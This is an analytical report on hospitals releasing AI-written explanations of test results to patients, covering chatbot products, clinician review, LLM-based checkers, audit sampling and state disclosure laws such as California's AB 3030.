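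Sutter also says that Emmie doesn't give personalized medical advice. But Sutter's chief digital officer, Laura Wilt, promised patients "answers specific to them and their health" in an April 2026 Newsweek article published in the Miami Herald, *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*. It is hard to give specific answers without sometimes giving advice. Emmie could repeat that the radiologist recommends a CT in 12 months, but if it added that the woman needn't worry because she has never smoked, it would be assessing her cancer risk.

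Berceau told TechTarget that access to the patient's chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety. This is the seller's claim, and the article gives no error rate to support it. He told Newsweek that Epic runs thousands of automated tests and monitors Emmie's output daily. This should help Epic notice if an update makes the answers worse, but a patient may ask a question unlike any in the tests.

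Epic doesn't show the chats to clinicians, mainly to protect patients' privacy. According to survey data that TechTarget cites, a quarter of patients prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms, and some of them might stop asking if their doctor could read the chats. Berceau acknowledged that the industry has no great answer to this yet. Because doctors can't see the chats, they can't correct a wrong answer unless the patient mentions it.

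### Oracle's portal

Oracle's announcement doesn't mention clinician review. The company wants the portal to reduce calls and general inquiries to staff, and describes patients asking questions and getting answers directly in the portal. Having a clinician approve each answer would defeat that purpose, so the answers almost certainly aren't reviewed.

Oracle says strong guardrails prevent the AI from giving diagnoses, medical advice or treatment recommendations. But one of the questions it suggests to patients is "How am I managing my diabetes?" Answering that requires judging whether the patient's blood sugar is too high, which is close to what a doctor does at a checkup. If the model only listed the numbers, it would follow the rule but wouldn't answer the question.

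Patients can use the source citations to catch some hallucinations. If the chatbot tells the woman that her nodule has grown, she can check the cited report and see that it mentions no earlier scan. Citations help less with omissions, because if the chatbot leaves out the repeat CT, she has no citation to follow.

### PatientGPT

Hartford HealthCare is more open about the lack of review. In its *Terms of Service*, which cover PatientGPT and its virtual care service, it warns that AI outputs "may not be reviewed in real time" and may contain omissions. It provides the AI tools "as is".

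Hartford and K Health say that PatientGPT does not "operate autonomously", while TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* describes it as answering patients' medical questions autonomously. Both descriptions can be fair, because Hartford seems to mean that PatientGPT doesn't diagnose or prescribe and that it passes risky cases to people. But no clinician has to approve an answer before the patient reads it, so PatientGPT counts as direct release.

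PatientGPT has more supervision after it answers than Emmie has at Sutter. During the beta phase, Hartford promised oversight by licensed providers. Clinicians can see summaries of the chats, and patients can paste a summary into a message to their own doctor. According to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026), a second AI agent reviews conversations for quality and safety and sends them to a clinician if necessary. PatientGPT can also ask follow-up questions, so a patient who asks a routine question about a drug may end up in a virtual visit because of a symptom she hadn't thought important.

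The later check can still help. A clinician who read the woman's chat the next morning and saw that PatientGPT had called the nodule harmless could phone her long before the repeat scan was due. But he would be too late if she had asked whether to go to the emergency room that night.

Hartford tested PatientGPT before offering it widely. *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) reports that Hartford conducted two studies under an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, and analyzed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety. The article doesn't give the results. Even if reviewers found no serious mistakes in the 200 interactions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 95% confidence level.

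HealthTech reports that Hartford is on track to invite more than a million adults to try PatientGPT by the end of 2026. If a tenth of them asked one question each, a 1.5% error rate would mean 1,500 serious mistakes. The real rate may be far lower, but Hartford would need to review thousands of chats to show that.

K Health is also expanding. *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Novant Health in the Carolinas is embedding PatientGPT in its portal, and *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes a similar launch at Atlantic Health.

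### Automatic definitions for children's scans

The largest published trial of direct release in this area used a tool simpler than a chatbot. Between January 2024 and November 2025, Andrew Johnston of Stanford and colleagues at Stanford and Duke University offered families an automatically converted, patient-friendly version of every imaging report at two children's hospitals. The main results, given in AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*, cover 391,713 exams.

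Families viewed 50.5% of the standard reports but only 9% (roughly 35,000) of the new patient-friendly ones. The rate depended heavily on the type of scan.

| Type of scan | Patient-friendly reports viewed |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 5.4% |
| Ultrasound | 14.2% |
| CT | 18.9% |
| MRI | 19.7% |

Parents probably needed less help with an X-ray than with an MRI. If a child has a broken wrist, a doctor has usually shown the parents the picture before they go home. An MRI report is longer, and the family may wait days to discuss it.

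In a survey, 92.6% of respondents said the explanations and diagrams improved their understanding, and 91% felt better prepared for follow-up visits. AuntMinnie gives no response rate. The families who answered had presumably opened the patient-friendly version, so we can infer little from the 92.6% about the large majority who never looked at it. Families who found it useless also had less reason to fill in a survey.

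Scanslated doesn't appear to be a language model in the sense used here, although AuntMinnie calls its reports AI-generated. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Royal Health, which offers Scanslated in its own portal, the software leaves the radiologist's text unchanged and underlines terms that the patient can tap for a definition. Radiologists wrote the library of more than 11,000 definitions in advance. The software uses AI to recognize the terms and the type of scan, and it doesn't paraphrase or summarize anything.

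This design avoids the most dangerous errors. The woman with the nodule would still see the sentence recommending a repeat CT, because the software can't delete it, and she wouldn't read a generated claim that the spot was harmless. The software might attach the wrong definition to an ambiguous term, but a radiologist has approved the definition's wording. But she would have to put the definitions together herself, and she could learn what "indeterminate" and "nodule" mean without understanding that she has to book a scan.

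The study therefore provides no evidence about how often an unreviewed LLM makes mistakes. It does show that a hospital can release patient-friendly text automatically for two years and that most families won't open it. The Vermont trial, in which Scanslated seemed to help patients more than Gemini's explanations did, adds some support for the simpler design. According to Radiology Today, PocketHealth also offers patient-friendly reports in an interactive format.

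### An explanation while the patient is reading

The first argument for direct release is speed. In Vermont, patients waited days for simplified reports that reviewers had to check. Scanslated takes one or two seconds, according to Royal Health, and a chatbot answers while the patient is still looking at the result. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, told HealthTech that waiting for the clinic to reply creates an "information vacuum" and leads many patients to use search engines.

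Products that skip the clinician's check deliver explanations quickly, but a radiologist who approves the explanation while signing the report can be just as fast. Speed is a much better argument against waiting for the ordering clinician, and for using a chatbot to answer follow-up questions, than it is against the radiologist's check.

It is less clear how much a faster explanation improves a patient's health. The woman's next CT is a year away, so getting an explanation on Tuesday evening instead of Wednesday morning won't change her treatment, though it might spare her a bad night. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, the study of heart ultrasound explanations, 100 patients and 85 relatives rated anxiety relief at almost 4.6 out of 5 on average, the highest of the four things they rated. The study had no comparison group.

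Supporters can also argue that review adds little to the benefit of having an explanation at all. In the Colorado study, explanations cut the share of volunteers' answers that missed the radiologist's main point by 13 percentage points. If that held for 1,000 patients, explanations would prevent about 130 misunderstandings. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of explanations contain a clinically significant error, which would be nine in 1,000. Reviewers who catch a third of errors would stop three of those nine.

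This is probably the best argument for direct release, though the numbers are weak. The Colorado figures come from four volunteers, and the 0.9% comes from fixed texts, not chats. A misunderstanding about mild sinus disease matters much less than a missing scan, so the three errors that reviewers stop could outweigh many of the 130. The argument works only if the hospital would otherwise send nothing. If it has the staff to check explanations promptly, patients can have both benefits.

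### Patients who would get no comment

Many results get no comment from a doctor, and a chatbot could explain all of them without adding to anyone's inbox. Cost matters too. Siddiqui told TechTarget that Reid Health, whose patients often have no other hospital to turn to, lacked the staff and money to build its own chatbot, so it used the one Epic offered.

However, a chatbot reaches only the patients who ask, and the pediatric study suggests that this may be a small share. Only nine in 100 people opened the patient-friendly report, so making an explanation available doesn't mean that patients will read it. A doctor who comments on just 30 of every 100 results would reach more patients, 15 in 100, if half of those 30 open the portal and read the comment. A hospital could get more patients to read the explanation by placing it directly above the report instead of behind a link, and parents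 of children with broken wrists may not be typical.

The patients who most need an explanation may be the least likely to ask for one. Most people who read their results early think they understand them, and some must be wrong. If the woman reads "6 mm", decides that this is tiny and closes the report, she has no question to type. An automatic explanation would at least show her the information about the repeat scan.

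Some evidence suggests that chatbots help people with less education. *‘This isn’t just hype’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes preliminary research at UC San Diego Health on a chatbot for test results. Three out of four of the about 120 respondents said they were very or extremely likely to use it again, and people with less education gave it significantly higher scores. These results are encouraging, but the respondents had already agreed to try the chatbot, so we can't tell who would open it unprompted. The figures come from Christopher Longhurst, an executive at the health system who took part in the study himself and was "quite bullish" about the feature.

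A hospital could avoid the problem by sending an explanation with every result, and some doctors outside the United States want to move toward this. *Patient portals and radiology reports*, from the *British Columbia Medical Journal*, proposes leaving the radiologist's report unchanged and adding a brief summary generated automatically by the portal. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* presents 2,965 patient evaluations of simplified reports from Italy, where patients can read their radiology reports in a national electronic record. Use of that record still varies widely by region, so even an automatic explanation would miss patients who never log in.

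### The competition with ChatGPT

Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT* cites a KFF poll finding that 32% of American adults already use AI chatbots for health questions. Supporters of direct release say that if people will ask an AI anyway, it should be one that knows their medical history and can connect them to a doctor. Allon Bloch, K Health's chief executive, admitted to Newsweek that his product will make some mistakes but said that leaving patients without good information or a doctor could be "way worse".

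He sells the product, but the comparison is fair. The hospital's chatbot should be compared with a public chatbot rather than a careful doctor if the patient would otherwise paste three lines of a report into the public one. A model given only those lines can't take into account that the patient is 58 and has never smoked. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) also gives missing context as a reason AI answers go wrong.

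The hospital's advantage is shrinking, though. In January 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their own medical records (TechTarget, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health for consumer use*). In September, it announced tools that let healthcare organizations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). A woman who connects records from two hospitals to ChatGPT Health might get a better answer about her nodule than she would from Sutter's Emmie, which can't access the other hospital's scans.

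Hospitals still have two advantages. Their portals fall under HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical information, while OpenAI hasn't said that ChatGPT Health complies with it. Hospitals can also offer an appointment in the same window as the explanation. That could be valuable because 42% of people who used an AI chatbot didn't follow up with a doctor, according to early data that TechTarget cites, though many of them may not have needed to.

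Hospitals don't always use the second advantage, which is that their chatbot can be connected to the patient's doctor. At Sutter, doctors can't see a patient's chat with Emmie, and Emmie can't book appointments. Jordan Dale, the Houston Methodist physician in Benton's article, wants patients who use ChatGPT Health to show him the chat. Doctors can ask the same of patients who use Emmie, but then Emmie is no better connected to the doctor than ChatGPT Health is.

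To test whether hospital chatbots are safer than general ones like ChatGPT, researchers could ask both the same questions about the same results and count the serious errors. They would also need to know whether patients switch from ChatGPT to the hospital's chatbot. If ChatGPT users keep using it, and patients who would have waited for their doctor ask the hospital's chatbot instead, the hospital has added unreviewed answers without replacing worse ones.

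Vanderbilt University Medical Center is competing with a different kind of tool, which TechTarget describes as a virtual assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and helps them write a better message to their care team. It doesn't give medical advice. Chetan Aher, a physician and administrator at Vanderbilt, believes that patients who write to their care team want an answer from that team, not from a bot. This approach keeps a clinician responsible for every answer, but patients have to wait for a reply, and their messages add to clinicians' already full inboxes.

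### Harm that would be hard to notice

The doctors and researchers Newsweek interviewed disagreed about these products. The article reports no case of one harming a patient, but this is weak reassurance because such harm could go unnoticed. If Emmie told the woman that she needed no further scans, her doctor wouldn't see the chat, and she would look like any other patient who had missed an appointment. If she were diagnosed with cancer three years later, she might not connect it with the chat.

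Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, called the chatbots a "net positive" because people need care after clinics close, but he asked how hospitals would monitor them. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University wants hospitals to hold patient-facing AI to the same standard as any other clinical tool, and she said this doesn't always happen. Jeff Flaks, Hartford HealthCare's chief executive, says his health system can monitor quality because PatientGPT is inside its own ecosystem, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Hartford could make that claim more convincing by publishing how many chats its clinicians have read and how many contained serious errors.

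Most of the benefits that hospitals have published for Emmie concern tasks other than explaining test results. Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart* reports a 58% drop in billing-related messages at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and nearly 750 hours of staff time saved on rescheduling at Ochsner Health in New Orleans. Neither figure measures whether patients understand their biopsy results better or get the right follow-up.

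Kemp, Short and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Friendly Radiology Reporting*, made interactive, patient-friendly reports available to everyone who had a scan at seven outpatient imaging centers. According to Radiology Business, 45% of survey respondents had shown the report to their regular provider, and the researchers concluded that such reports may not discourage patients from following up. They also thought the reports could reduce phone calls and messages about imaging. The study did not use a chatbot, which might have a different effect because it can give a patient an answer that sounds final.

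Hartford has an unusually good opportunity to find out because it is inviting a million adults over several months and could randomize the order of the invitations. Among patients whose radiologist recommended another scan, it could then compare how many in the earlier and later groups had it on time. Hartford would eventually have to invite everyone, so the comparison would work best for scans due within a few weeks or months. For a nodule that needs a repeat CT in 12 months, it would have to leave some patients uninvited for more than a year.

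## Rules and software that decide which explanations need review

When clinicians must approve every explanation, they spend most of their review time on ones that were already correct. Reviewing only some explanations cuts that time. Which ones they review can depend on the test result, the wording or a second model's assessment of the explanation.

### Sorting by result

The simplest rule is to release explanations of normal results and hold the rest. It suits blood tests because the laboratory already flags values outside the reference range. Even there it can fail, since a patient's hemoglobin may drop sharply over a year and still be in range.

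Most radiology reports carry no such flag, but breast imaging reports do, because radiologists give each result a BI-RADS category. Category 1 is normal, 2 is benign, 3 is probably benign but needs an early repeat, and 4 to 6 range from suspicious to proven cancer. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images. According to ESR's *ChatGPT-4o powers AI-generated simplified breast imaging reports for enhanced patient comprehension*, ChatGPT-4o simplified reports in categories 0 to 2 effectively but had more trouble with 3 to 6, especially 3. The completeness of the simplified reports also differed significantly between categories.

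Patients seem to gain most from the explanations that are safest to release. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 70% of ratings gave the AI-written reports 4 or 5 out of 5 for simplicity, compared with 43% for the radiologists' reports, and the advantage was clearest in categories 1 and 2. A hospital could reasonably start by releasing those two categories directly. It should hold category 0 for review, even though the model handles it well, because a woman could be harmed if she doesn't learn that she has to come back for more images.

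Other hospitals may prefer to release everything except cancer and similar findings. Suppose the software holds any report that contains "cancer", "carcinoma", "tumor", "malignant" or "metastasis". The radiologist who described the 6 mm nodule used none of these words, so the woman would get her explanation at once, even if it did not mention the repeat CT. The same rule would hold a report that reads "no malignant cells", which is good news. A safer rule would hold every report in which the radiologist recommends another test.

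Patients with newly diagnosed cancer can usually read the pathologist's report immediately, so holding the explanation for review makes the people with the most frightening reports wait longest for help understanding them. If normal results always come with an explanation, a patient who finds none may also guess that the news is bad. The hospital could reduce the distress by attaching a standard note, written by clinicians, that gives a time by which someone will call.

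### Limiting what the model may write

A hospital can also reduce the need for review by restricting the explanation. Models don't always follow restrictions in the prompt, but ordinary software can check some of them afterward. It can hold an explanation that omits a number from the source report or recommends something the radiologist didn't. Paschali and colleagues, who tested models with altered reports, suggest a rule that sends an explanation to a person if it lacks the words for severity or body region. They also think checks for added recommendations and unwarranted reasoning would catch most of the hallucinations that matter to patients.

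These checks are easy to run but crude. "Your right lung has a 6 mm spot, and you need a scan in 12 months if you feel unwell" contains the correct side, size and interval, but it is dangerously wrong because it makes the scan depend on whether the patient feels unwell.

Stanford's RadGPT restricts the model further by having it explain the concepts in a report and answer questions about them, rather than rewrite the report. According to Stanford HAI's *New Large Language Model Helps Patients Understand Their Radiology Reports* (2025), the researchers took five concepts from each of 30 reports. Radiology Business says they also had a model write questions and answers from the report's impression without extracting concepts first.

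The woman with the nodule would still have the radiologist's own sentences, as with Scanslated, but RadGPT might not pick the repeat CT as one of the five concepts it explains.

Even explaining a report's terms can add information that the report doesn't contain. Stanford HAI gives the example of a knee MRI with "mild intrasubstance degeneration" of the meniscus, a cushion of tissue in the joint. The plain version compares the meniscus to a pillow that has gone a little flat "but still can function". The quoted finding doesn't mention function, so this is a small medical judgment, and a patient with a painful knee might disagree with it. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026) found that when a system looked up outside definitions, wrong matches and unrelated definitions could add information that the report didn't support. As of June 2025, nobody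 had tested RadGPT in a clinic.

### Stanford's rubric

Researchers at Stanford have also written a rubric for deciding whether an explanation is fit to send, which Bonnie Armstrong and colleagues published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*, 19 people developed it through rounds of surveys and workshops with lay participants and a panel from several professions.

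Graders score each explanation 1, 2 or 3 on clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. A 1 means unsafe or unacceptable, and the hospital shouldn't send an explanation that gets a 1 on anything except verbosity.

Under this rule, good grades can't make up for a bad one. Suppose the woman's explanation is clear, kind and short but calls the nodule harmless. It might score 1 for certainty and 3 for everything else. The rule would block it despite its average of 2.6. An explanation whose only fault was being far too long would still go out.

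To test the rubric, the team had GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write explanations of deliberately varied quality from public radiology reports. People and software then applied the rubric to these explanations. The table gives agreement as a percentage or as α or κ, which are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Who graded | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
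| Three lay and three radiologist members of the research team | Overall grades of the two groups, 60 explanations | α = 0.87 |
| 19 lay participants | Their grades with each other's, six pairs of reports | α = 0.51 |
| 12 radiologists | Their grades with each other's, six pairs of reports | α = 0.65 |
| Lay participants | Their own decision to send with the rule's decision | 91.2% |
| Radiologists | Their own decision to send with the rule's decision | 95.8% |
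| 80 lay participants in a wider test | Their grades with the reference grades, 480 explanations | κ = 0.43 |
| The same 80 participants | Their own decision to send with the rule's decision | 73.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Its grades with the reference grades, 480 explanations | κ = 0.44 |
| ChatGPT-5 | The rule's decision from its grades with the decision from the reference grades | 88.1% |

The agreement of 0.87 comes from six members of the research team, who presumably knew the rubric well. People outside the team agreed much less. A hospital that gave the rubric to its own staff should expect agreement closer to the lower figures, at least until it had trained them.

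The 91.2% and 95.8% figures measure agreement between each person's overall judgment and the decision that the rule derives from that same person's grades. A radiologist who overlooked a missing repeat scan would probably give the explanation good grades and also want to send it, so the two would match. The figures therefore show that the rule captures how people decide, but not that they decide correctly. In the wider test, agreement fell to 73.5%.

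ChatGPT-5 graded about as well as the 80 lay participants, so software could take over that job, although neither graded very well. ChatGPT-5's grades led to a different decision from the reference grades in about 57 of the 480 cases. AuntMinnie doesn't report how many of those 57 were unsafe explanations that the software would have released, which is the important number for a hospital. Armstrong and colleagues want more training and validation before anyone relies on AI to apply the rubric.

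### A second model as the checker

Aali, Bikia and colleagues trained models specifically to check medical text, using a method called MedVAL (*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, 2025). One model writes a correct text and a text with deliberate errors from the same source, and a validator model estimates how serious the errors in each are. If the estimates fit the errors the first model was told to introduce, the pair becomes training data, so no doctor has to label it.

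The trained checker assigns each text one of four risk levels. An expert doesn't need to review texts at level 1, may review those at level 2, must review those at level 3 and must rewrite those at level 4. Stanford's rubric only separates texts to send from texts to block, while this checker also identifies a middle group that clinicians can review.

To test MedVAL, twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written texts, including 190 simplified radiology impressions. After MedVAL training, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 79.2% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe and passed 90.6% of the safe ones. Without the training, it flagged 83.5% of the unsafe texts but passed only 86.1% of the safe ones. The training therefore reduced false alarms but let more unsafe texts through, which may make it the wrong choice for a hospital where nobody reads the texts that pass.

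These rates cover all six kinds of text in the test, including translations and answers about medication. The researchers told the models to put errors into most of the texts, and mistakes a good model makes by accident may be subtler and harder to flag.

Evidence from other medical tasks is mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies in which one model graded another's output. In the 13 studies compared on raw agreement, the models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). In ten studies, κ ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78). In 13 studies, correlations with experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 (median 0.69).

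Raw agreement with experts is a poor guide to how a checker would perform on explanations. If 1% of explanations contain a serious error, a program that approved everything would agree with experts 99% of the time. One model in the review, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a κ of 0.78 when it validated unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered, which are the kind a checker needs to catch.

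Experts don't always agree with each other. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 15 reviewers judged whether each of ten AI-written explanations was safe, and their raw agreement was 78.1%. Paschali and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with two radiologists slightly better than the radiologists agreed with each other (0.55 to 0.56 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect), though both figures are low.

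Li and colleagues also warn that a checker from the same model family as the writer may make the same mistakes. If GPT-4 misreads an abbreviation, a related model may misread it too and approve the explanation. This risk applies to hospitals because OpenAI's models wrote the explanations in most of the research on rewritten radiology reports and did the checking in 90 of the 134 studies. Checkers may also score fluent text highly despite factual mistakes, or flag errors that aren't there.

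To avoid blind spots shared by the model that writes explanations and the model that checks them, a hospital could use a checker from another company, but that checker may be weaker than the writing model. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, used a model from Mistral to check 103 summaries written by Claude Sonnet 3.7. The summaries were for clinicians rather than patients, and condensed what cancer patients had entered in an app, such as symptoms and weight. The Mistral model's scores averaged 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.86 for completeness.

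When the researchers read the summaries with low completeness scores, they found that most had lost points for not repeating the patient's name, which the prompt had asked for in every sentence. A clinician who received these as flagged texts would soon stop taking the flags seriously. In another case, the checker reported an error because a summary gave the date of an assessment as November 21 instead of November 21, 2025, which looks more like the checker's mistake than the writer's.

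Mistral also found real problems, including a wrong weight and a completed chemotherapy appointment that the summary called upcoming. Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' in London rated summaries too, but on different criteria, so the study has no figure for how often they agreed with Mistral. The study raises the possibility that Mistral is less accurate than Claude, which wrote the summaries, but doesn't compare the two directly. The clinicians gave low ratings where they expected medication details that the app had never passed to Claude, a gap that a checker with the same data could hardly have found.

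A checker that compares an explanation with its source report has a similar limit, because it will miss any mistake the radiologist dictated. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a tool called RAD-LINTER that instead compares the report with the findings of image-reading software. It correctly classified 98.5% of test pairs as consistent or inconsistent, compared with 80.5% for a simpler rule-based program. Its developers have not yet tested it on images paired with the reports written about them, or shown that its flags help clinicians correct errors.

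### The same 10,000 explanations with a checker

The residual-error formula can be used to compare a checker with full sign-off. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 explanations are wrong and that reviewers catch a third of the errors they see. A checker flags 1,000 explanations, including 80 of the wrong ones. Reviewers read only those 1,000 and catch about 27 errors, which leaves 73.

Full sign-off would leave 67 wrong explanations. The hospital accepts about six more than that and, at a minute per explanation, cuts review time from 167 hours to 17. The review time per error caught falls from 5 hours to less than 40 minutes.

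MedVAL's test suggests that the assumed checker is realistic. At the rates measured there, the trained GPT-4o would flag about 1,010 explanations, including 79 wrong ones. The next table shows the same calculation for other checkers in the study.

| Checker | Explanations flagged | Wrong ones among them | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained | 1,010 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1,460 | 84 | 72 |
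| GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini together, both trained | 1,919 | 87 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 4,448 | 92 | 69 |

A hospital that switched from the first checker to the last would more than quadruple its clinicians' reading and save about four patients from a wrong explanation. When reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors in what they read, a more sensitive checker is hardly worth the extra reading, and the hospital would do better to improve the review.

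A first step could be to give reviewers more time for each flagged explanation. At three minutes each, enough to go through the source report point by point, they would need 50 hours, less than a third of the time for full sign-off. The flags might also make them more attentive, because 8% of flagged explanations are wrong, compared with 1% of all explanations. If reviewers caught 42% of the flagged errors, partial review would catch as many errors as full sign-off. If they caught two-thirds, 47 errors would remain.

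This is plausible but far from certain. The drafts in Biro's simulation were faulty more often, and the physicians still missed most of the errors. Reviewers could also become less attentive, since 920 of the 1,000 flags are false alarms. If they dismissed most flags and caught only a tenth of the flagged errors, 92 errors would remain.

The analysis so far treats all errors as equally harmful. The table below uses the earlier invented mix of 70 false alarms about the patient's health, each with a weight of 1, and 30 missing scans, each with a weight of 10.

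| Situation | Errors left | Weighted harm left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 370 |
| Full sign-off, reviewers catch a third | 67 | 247 |
| Checker flags 56 false alarms and 24 missing scans, reviewers catch a third | 73 | 271 |
| Checker flags 70 false alarms and 10 missing scans, reviewers catch a third | 73 | 313 |
| Checker flags 56 false alarms and 24 missing scans, reviewers catch two-thirds | 47 | 173 |
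| Checker flags 70 false alarms and 10 missing scans, reviewers catch two-thirds | 47 | 257 |

In the last row, attentive reviewers leave 20 fewer errors than full sign-off does, but more harm, because they never see 20 of the explanations that omit a recommended scan. A checker is likely to fail this way because software, like a human reviewer, can spot an alarming word more easily than an omission. Before buying a checker, a hospital should therefore ask how many missing recommendations it flags, not just how many errors it flags overall.

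The hospital could also withhold all the flagged explanations. This would take no review time and leave only 20 errors, far fewer than in any row of the table, because reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors in flagged explanations, and those errors reach patients. But 920 patients would not receive a correct explanation, and many of them would probably have long or complicated reports. Having the model write a new explanation and checking that one too might help some of these patients, although a model that misread a report once may misread it again.

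### Auditing explanations that nobody read

Once a hospital releases explanations without review, it can learn what the checker misses only by having someone read a random sample of them. This audit usually comes too late to protect the patients in the sample, though a clinician who finds a missing scan can still call the patient. It protects later patients if the hospital looks for the cause of the fault and for other explanations that share it.

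Once a checker has removed most errors, the rest are rare enough that an audit can easily miss them. In the example, the 9,000 unflagged explanations contain 20 wrong ones. Auditors who read 300 of the 9,000 and caught every error in them would still find none about half the time. If they caught only a third of the errors they read, they would find none four times out of five. The hospital might take such a result as proof that the checker works.

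The sample would need about 1,250 explanations to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. At a minute each, the audit would take 21 hours, longer than reviewing all the flagged explanations. A hospital probably wouldn't do this every month, but it could when it first turns the checker on and again whenever the company changes the model.

Auditors can find more errors by sampling explanations where harm is likely. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,000 unflagged explanations come from reports that recommend another test. Those 1,500 would include every explanation that omits a recommended scan and that the checker failed to flag. Reading them all would take 25 hours. If auditors only checked that each explanation mentions the recommended test and its date, ten seconds each might be enough, for a total of about four hours. The hospital could then do the check before release, and the woman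 with the nodule would learn about her repeat CT from the first version she read.

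## Disclosure duties and medical-device rules

A California hospital that sends a patient an AI-written explanation of her test results must tell her that AI wrote it, unless a clinician read it first. Federal device law also treats the two cases differently, because Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals but not software that advises patients.

### California's AB 3030

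The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect on January 1, 2025. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information", meaning anything that relates to a patient's health status. This excludes messages about scheduling and billing but clearly covers an explanation of a scan, biopsy or blood test.

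The hospital has to include a disclaimer that generative AI produced the communication, and clear instructions for reaching a human. In a letter, email or similar message, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat it must stay visible throughout, so Sutter Health, which is in California, has to keep it on screen while a patient asks Emmie about her results. The law doesn't specify the wording or require a warning that the text may be wrong. It also doesn't cover OpenAI when a patient pastes her report into ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not a clinic or a doctor's office.

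None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. The provider can be anyone licensed under the healing arts provisions of California's professional code, including the radiologist, the ordering clinician, and nurses or pharmacists who have never met the patient. Read literally, the definition also includes veterinarians.

The law doesn't define "read and reviewed". A doctor who clicks "approve" without opening the explanation has not read it. But a doctor who reads the explanation without comparing it with the source report could plausibly claim the exemption, even though he would probably not notice if the explanation left out a repeat scan that the report recommended. The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the hospital to keep a record of the review.

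California's law also doesn't say when the review must happen. Hartford's clinicians may look at a PatientGPT chat the next morning, but a California hospital could hardly rely on a review that late to omit the disclaimer, since any disclaimer has to be there when the patient reads the text.

The exemption probably doesn't persuade many hospitals to start reviewing AI-written explanations. Adding a disclaimer to a template takes a few minutes once, while reading every explanation can take hundreds of hours a year, so a hospital that prefers direct release will add the disclaimer. The exemption matters more to a hospital whose doctors already sign off on explanations, because the hospital can drop the disclaimer no matter how quickly they read. If those doctors miss as many errors as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, patients could receive faulty explanations and never learn that AI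 was involved.

Under partial review, some patients would see the disclaimer and others wouldn't. A patient who knew the law could infer that a clinician had read any explanation without a disclaimer, but few will know the law. California could have required a disclaimer in both cases, with an added line when a clinician has reviewed the text. This would give patients more information with almost no added burden.

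State agencies enforce the law against licensed facilities and clinics through their existing powers, and the state's medical boards enforce it against physicians. The law creates no separate fine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) supported the bill, which lawmakers had by then narrowed to clinical information.

A related California law, AB 489, took effect in January 2026. It bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice when none is. An unreviewed explanation that ends with the doctor's name could violate it.

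Other states have different rules. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients about AI used in connection with their care, and has no exemption for clinician-reviewed text. Providers must generally tell the patient by the date of the service, so one notice at check-in might be enough. Utah requires licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI in "high-risk" interactions, which can include medical advice. The Utah rule fits a chatbot better than a fixed explanation because it concerns people interacting with the AI.

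### How patients react to being told

Patients like AI-written messages slightly less when told that AI wrote them. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,400 patients at Duke Health about replies to invented messages, including one about a possible cancer. On a five-point scale, patients were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with human-written ones. Telling them that AI wrote a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points. More than three-quarters were satisfied whatever the researchers told them about authorship.

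If the drop is that small, hospitals have little to lose by disclosing. But these patients were judging imaginary messages, and a real patient with a possible cancer might care more about whether her doctor wrote the message.

A second experiment suggests that adding a doctor's name doesn't remove the penalty. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and told them it came from a physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had played any part, and they were less willing to follow it. A hospital whose clinicians sign off on AI-written explanations therefore has a reason to use California's exemption and not disclose the AI's role.

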